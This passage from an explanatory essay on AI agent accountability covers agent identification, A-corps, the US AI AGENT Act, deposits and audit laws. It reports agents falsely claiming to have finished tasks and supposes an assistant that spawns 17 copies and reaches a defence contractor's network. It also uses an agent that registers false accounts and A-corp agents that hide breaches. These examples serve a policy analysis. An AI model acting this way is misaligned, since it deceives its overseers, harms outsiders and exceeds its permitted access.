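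These signatures normally identify the company behind an agent but not the agent's owner. The woman's five accounts would appear as five visits by the same developer's agents. The signatures could still change the developer's incentives. Suppose a tenth of the developer's 10,000 customers would cancel if the reservation site banned all the developer's agents. The developer would lose $240,000 a year, so a 30% chance of a ban would justify spending $68,000 on the block. The ban would also punish the developer's other customers, most of whom did nothing wrong.

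To enforce a limit of one account per person, the site must also tell owners apart, though it doesn't need their names. An identity service could check who the woman is and give the reservation site a number that stands for her. All her agents would use that number there but a different one on every other site, so companies couldn't combine their records to track her across the internet. A court could order the service to reveal her name if she harmed someone. The service would still hold a list of names that hackers or an oppressive government might want, and a dissident might reasonably refuse to appear on it. Separate numbers would also prevent one site from warning another about her.

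An investigator also needs a record of what the agent did. The agent shouldn't write this record, since agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The surrounding software could log each action and send a digital fingerprint of the log to an outside body. The contents can't be read from the fingerprint, but it will no longer match if someone later alters the log. This would cost the developer little, but few developers are likely to volunteer evidence against their customers.

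With all these methods, a dishonest owner can still leave her agent unidentified and let it pass for a person in a browser. Sites could give identified agents faster service or higher limits, which would give honest owners a reason to identify theirs. Sites could then treat the remaining automated traffic with more suspicion. But a site that does this to every unidentified visitor also inconveniences people.

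Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. Gottheimer said that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* reports that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and cutting off agents on an organisation's network. That is a much smaller step than requiring a licence, but the standards would help a hospital, for example, discover an agent that a supplier had installed without telling it.

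### Why are agents hard to count?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection.

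They distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification connects an agent's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification determines which collection of software counts as one agent with its own goals, so that the law can penalise the agent itself. They compare having only thin identification to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for murders an employee committed but could not punish the employee.

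A penalty must also reach the right target. In their example, Anna always takes the blame for her identical twin, Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both.

Six features of AI agents make such targets hard to find. The examples here apply them to the restaurant booking.

| Difficulty | Example |
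|---|---|
| Swarms | The woman's agent starts 17 copies of itself to watch the page |
| Cooperation between models | One company's model makes the plan and another's fills in the forms |
| Gradual replacement | Over a year, the developer changes the agent's model, instructions and memory |
| Short lives | The copy that registered the accounts stops running minutes later |
| Copying | Two copies share their memories up to Thursday and then diverge |
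| Limited visibility | Nobody can tell from a model's internal numbers what it is trying to achieve |

### Could agents run companies of their own?

Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI agents would run it, but people would own it and have to disclose their ownership. The A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. The agent in charge would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with one of these agents could check its permission without having to decide whether it was the same agent they had dealt with before.

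If the woman's agents worked through an A-corp, each of the five accounts would carry the same company's signature. The A-corp couldn't claim that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat everything done with the company's key as the company's own act. A victim could follow the signatures back to the company and its owner. This would simplify the earlier case of a chain of four companies' agents, in which each company could blame the others.

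The proposal does less to make the owner pay. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which she would normally lose no more than she had invested in the A-corp. If she had invested $30, she would have little more to lose than the judgment-proof owner in the earlier example. They reply that an owner often couldn't have prevented the harm anyway, that courts can hold owners personally liable if a company has too little money or serves to conceal fraud, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps. They are willing to drop limited liability if it works badly. Another remedy would be to require A-corps to hold a minimum amount of capital.

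The A-corp is also meant to give the agents themselves a reason to behave. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the agents in charge would avoid having to pay damages that used up the company's assets. They would also share control only with agents that had the same goals, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. Over time, each surviving A-corp would act like a single agent with coherent goals.

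This argument works best for agents with long-term plans. An agent whose only goal is to book a table for Saturday has little use for the company's money after that. An agent that wants to protect the money has a reason to hide its breaches as well as to avoid them. Bankruptcy also removes only the companies that get caught. If victims recover their losses 5% of the time, as in the earlier example, an A-corp that opens false accounts may grow faster than one that doesn't.

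The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would prevent more crime than they caused. They do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and suggest that governments could enforce the rules where agents need something, such as computing power or access to American customers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), seems unlikely to support a legal status for agents. In September he promised to resist "this anthropomorphising of these tools", The Straits Times reported in *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

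### A right of access for registered agents

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced it in the Senate on 21 July. The provisions described here are from the June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

The draft covers online platforms with more than 50 million monthly American customers or subscribers. Each would have to provide an interface that lets a user's agent shop, post or change settings "on the same terms as a user". The company offering the agent would first have to register with the FTC. Senator Mark Warner (2026) also says in a summary of the draft that agents would have to make their authorisation clear to the sites they use.

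This would reverse the incentive to hide an agent's identity that Amazon's blocking creates. Registration would give the agent a right to enter, and a platform that turned it away would have to follow a procedure:

1. The platform reports the refusal and its reasons to the FTC.
2. It tells the agent's provider which privacy or security standard the agent failed to meet.
3. The provider gets time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, while the platform can keep the agent out.
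4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or lacked support.

A platform that connects its own agent to its store would also have to offer rivals an equivalent connection. Platforms would pay to build the interface. They could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost, complexity and risk "to the large online platform provider". The fee would not cover losses to other businesses, such as a restaurant left with empty tables.

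The right of access has several gaps. The reservation site in the example is probably too small to fall under the draft. Davis Wright Tremaine point out that the bill provides a separate entrance for agents but doesn't cover an agent that controls the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. A builder could therefore stay unregistered and keep using the entrance meant for people.

Registration might also prove little. The FTC could let providers certify themselves, and would then have up to 180 days to evaluate them. The draft is unclear about whether an agent would have to wait for the result before using the interface. A person who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider, so a hobbyist using OpenClaw would need to register too.

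Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, compares the draft to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products, and notes that the EU has had trouble enforcing it against Apple and Meta. Warner seems to have set more modest goals for now. He said in September that Congress could achieve only a set of safety protocols in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

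### Does loyalty to the user protect anyone else?

An agent with access to someone's email and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to the draft summary quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put a client's interests ahead of their own. This would protect shoppers. Amazon's own shopping agent, for example, would not be allowed to steer a customer to a worse product that earned Amazon more.

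The duties in the draft would do much less for the restaurant and the couple.

| Duty | Likely effect on the five false accounts |
|---|---|
| Don't benefit at the user's expense | None, since she gets her table |
| Avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user | Some, if the site is likely to catch and ban her |
| Follow her directions and reasonable expectations | None, unless she would expect the agent to obey the site's terms |
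| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | Possibly some, since a prudent person might not invent names |
| Keep real-time records and show them to her on request | Little, since she can have them deleted |

Loyalty therefore protects outsiders mainly when harming them is also risky for the user, and in some cases it makes the conflict worse. Suppose an agent found tables at six and eight, and booked the less convenient six o'clock table so that somebody else could eat at eight. An agent aligned with society might do that, but it would probably breach the duty to follow the user's reasonable expectations. The draft is less clear about an agent that refuses to open a second account. A cautious builder might remove such a safeguard if it feared a penalty for disloyalty, particularly as the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation.

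Other parts of the draft give outsiders some protection. An agent would get no more access than its user has, so a platform's limit of one account per person would still apply. A platform could exclude an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", but that clause wouldn't cover a first offence. An agent couldn't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties. That would make the chain of four agents shorter, or at least easier to follow.

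Users and platforms could complain to the FTC, but only about violations of the act. The couple could allege that the woman's agent had treated them badly, but most of the agent's duties are to her. The draft leaves much of the remaining problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals to prevent agents from harming businesses and the government. The group's task doesn't mention harm to other individuals. Davis Wright Tremaine add that the bill doesn't settle who would bear the loss when an agent acts without authority.

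Some scholars at the Cambridge workshop suggested that agents should owe fiduciary duties to a wider group, perhaps including the general public. Such an agent could consider harms that no law forbids. But people haven't agreed on how it should weigh one person's interests against another's, so its builder would decide.

A narrower remedy would state that loyalty never requires an agent to break the law or a site's published rules. This would protect a builder that blocks duplicate accounts. However, a platform could then write rules for its own benefit, such as a ban on comparing its prices with a competitor's, and loyal agents would be free to obey them. The exception might need to be limited to rules that protect other people or the site's security, and the FTC would then have many disputes to settle.

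### What could platforms ask of agents?

A platform could avoid some of these problems by making misconduct unprofitable. Suppose the reservation site takes a $20 deposit for each table and refunds it if the diners turn up or cancel by Friday. The owner whose agent released three tables on Saturday afternoon would lose $60, more than the $50 she gained. The site wouldn't have to trace her, and having no assets wouldn't protect her, because she would already have paid.

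She could adapt by telling her agent to release the tables on Friday evening, but the restaurant would then have a day to refill them. Deposits also hurt honest customers, since a diner whose child falls ill on Saturday loses $20 and some people can't afford a deposit. A site that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to invent violations, so it would be better for the money to go to the restaurant.

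Deposits are harder to use when the misconduct is difficult to see. If the site notices a breach with probability d, a deposit B deters an owner who gains g only if

d·B > g

A late cancellation is obvious, so the chance of detection, d, is close to 1. If a site catches only one fake review in ten and each earns its author $5, the deposit would have to exceed $50 to deter fake reviews, and few honest reviewers would pay that.

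**Rate limits.** If a site allows each account one request per minute, the woman's agent can make five a minute because it has five accounts. The limit works only if the site can link the accounts to one owner. A waiting list or lottery for cancelled tables would remove the advantage of constant checking, but false accounts would still provide extra places in the queue or extra entries in the lottery. The site would pay for the change but might save money on traffic.

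**Approval steps.** An agent can ask its owner for approval before doing something irreversible, such as sending a payment or publishing a post. This protects the owner against the agent's mistakes, but it protects other people only if she is willing to say no. The wording of the request could matter, since participants in the die game were more honest when cheating meant stating the lie themselves. An owner who would happily approve "Improve my chances of a table?" might hesitate over "Register under a false name?" If she approved the second request, she would also find it harder to claim later that she hadn't known. But builders have little reason to ask the more awkward question, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

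**Reputation records.** A site could give agents with a good history more freedom, so that their owners would have something to lose. But an owner could escape a bad record by starting again under a new name. "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", a 2001 paper by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, showed that a community can limit this by distrusting newcomers until they have proved themselves. That would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, including small developers trying to compete with Google or OpenAI.

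**Vetting of add-ons.** A marketplace such as ClawHub could reject skills that contain instructions for agents to open several accounts or hide who they are. It would have to pay reviewers to read each skill, since a malware scan would probably miss such instructions. A publisher could also add them in an update after approval, or host the skill somewhere else.

### What do audit laws cover?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes the control of its developer or user. It doesn't require an independent audit. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The restaurant's $120 is far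 below that threshold. Arbel and colleagues note that the law doesn't explain how to attribute an escape when a system consists of millions of copies.

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents, but some of its rules reach them.

| Rule | When it applies to an agent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | The agent does a listed task, such as screening job applicants | Risk management, automatic logs and human oversight |
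| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The agent runs on one of the most capable models | The model's provider tests it, reduces serious risks and reports serious incidents |
| Transparency | The agent deals directly with people | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI |

The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. When they do, organisations that use these systems will have to keep logs for at least six months. For most listed tasks, the provider will judge its own compliance. The restaurant errand isn't on the list. The transparency rule would cover an agent that telephoned the restaurant, but probably not one that filled in a form on the reservation site. The Act therefore mainly covers important decisions about people and very large dangers, and leaves out most of the small harms that an agent can repeat thousands of times.

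Outside auditors could examine agents more widely, but a builder that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The draft AI AGENT Act tries to prevent this by barring the FTC from recognising a certifier that is controlled by, or gets most of its revenue from, any single provider or platform. A certifier with three equally large customers could still qualify, even if all its income came from companies it was supposed to check. An agent it certified would be presumed to have met its duties unless the FTC proved otherwise.

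An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution. A levy on agent providers could finance a similar fund.

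Even an honest auditor can enforce only the standard it is given. The June draft would require certifiers to check at least an agent's duties to its user, and a certifier that checked only those duties might well approve the agent with five accounts.
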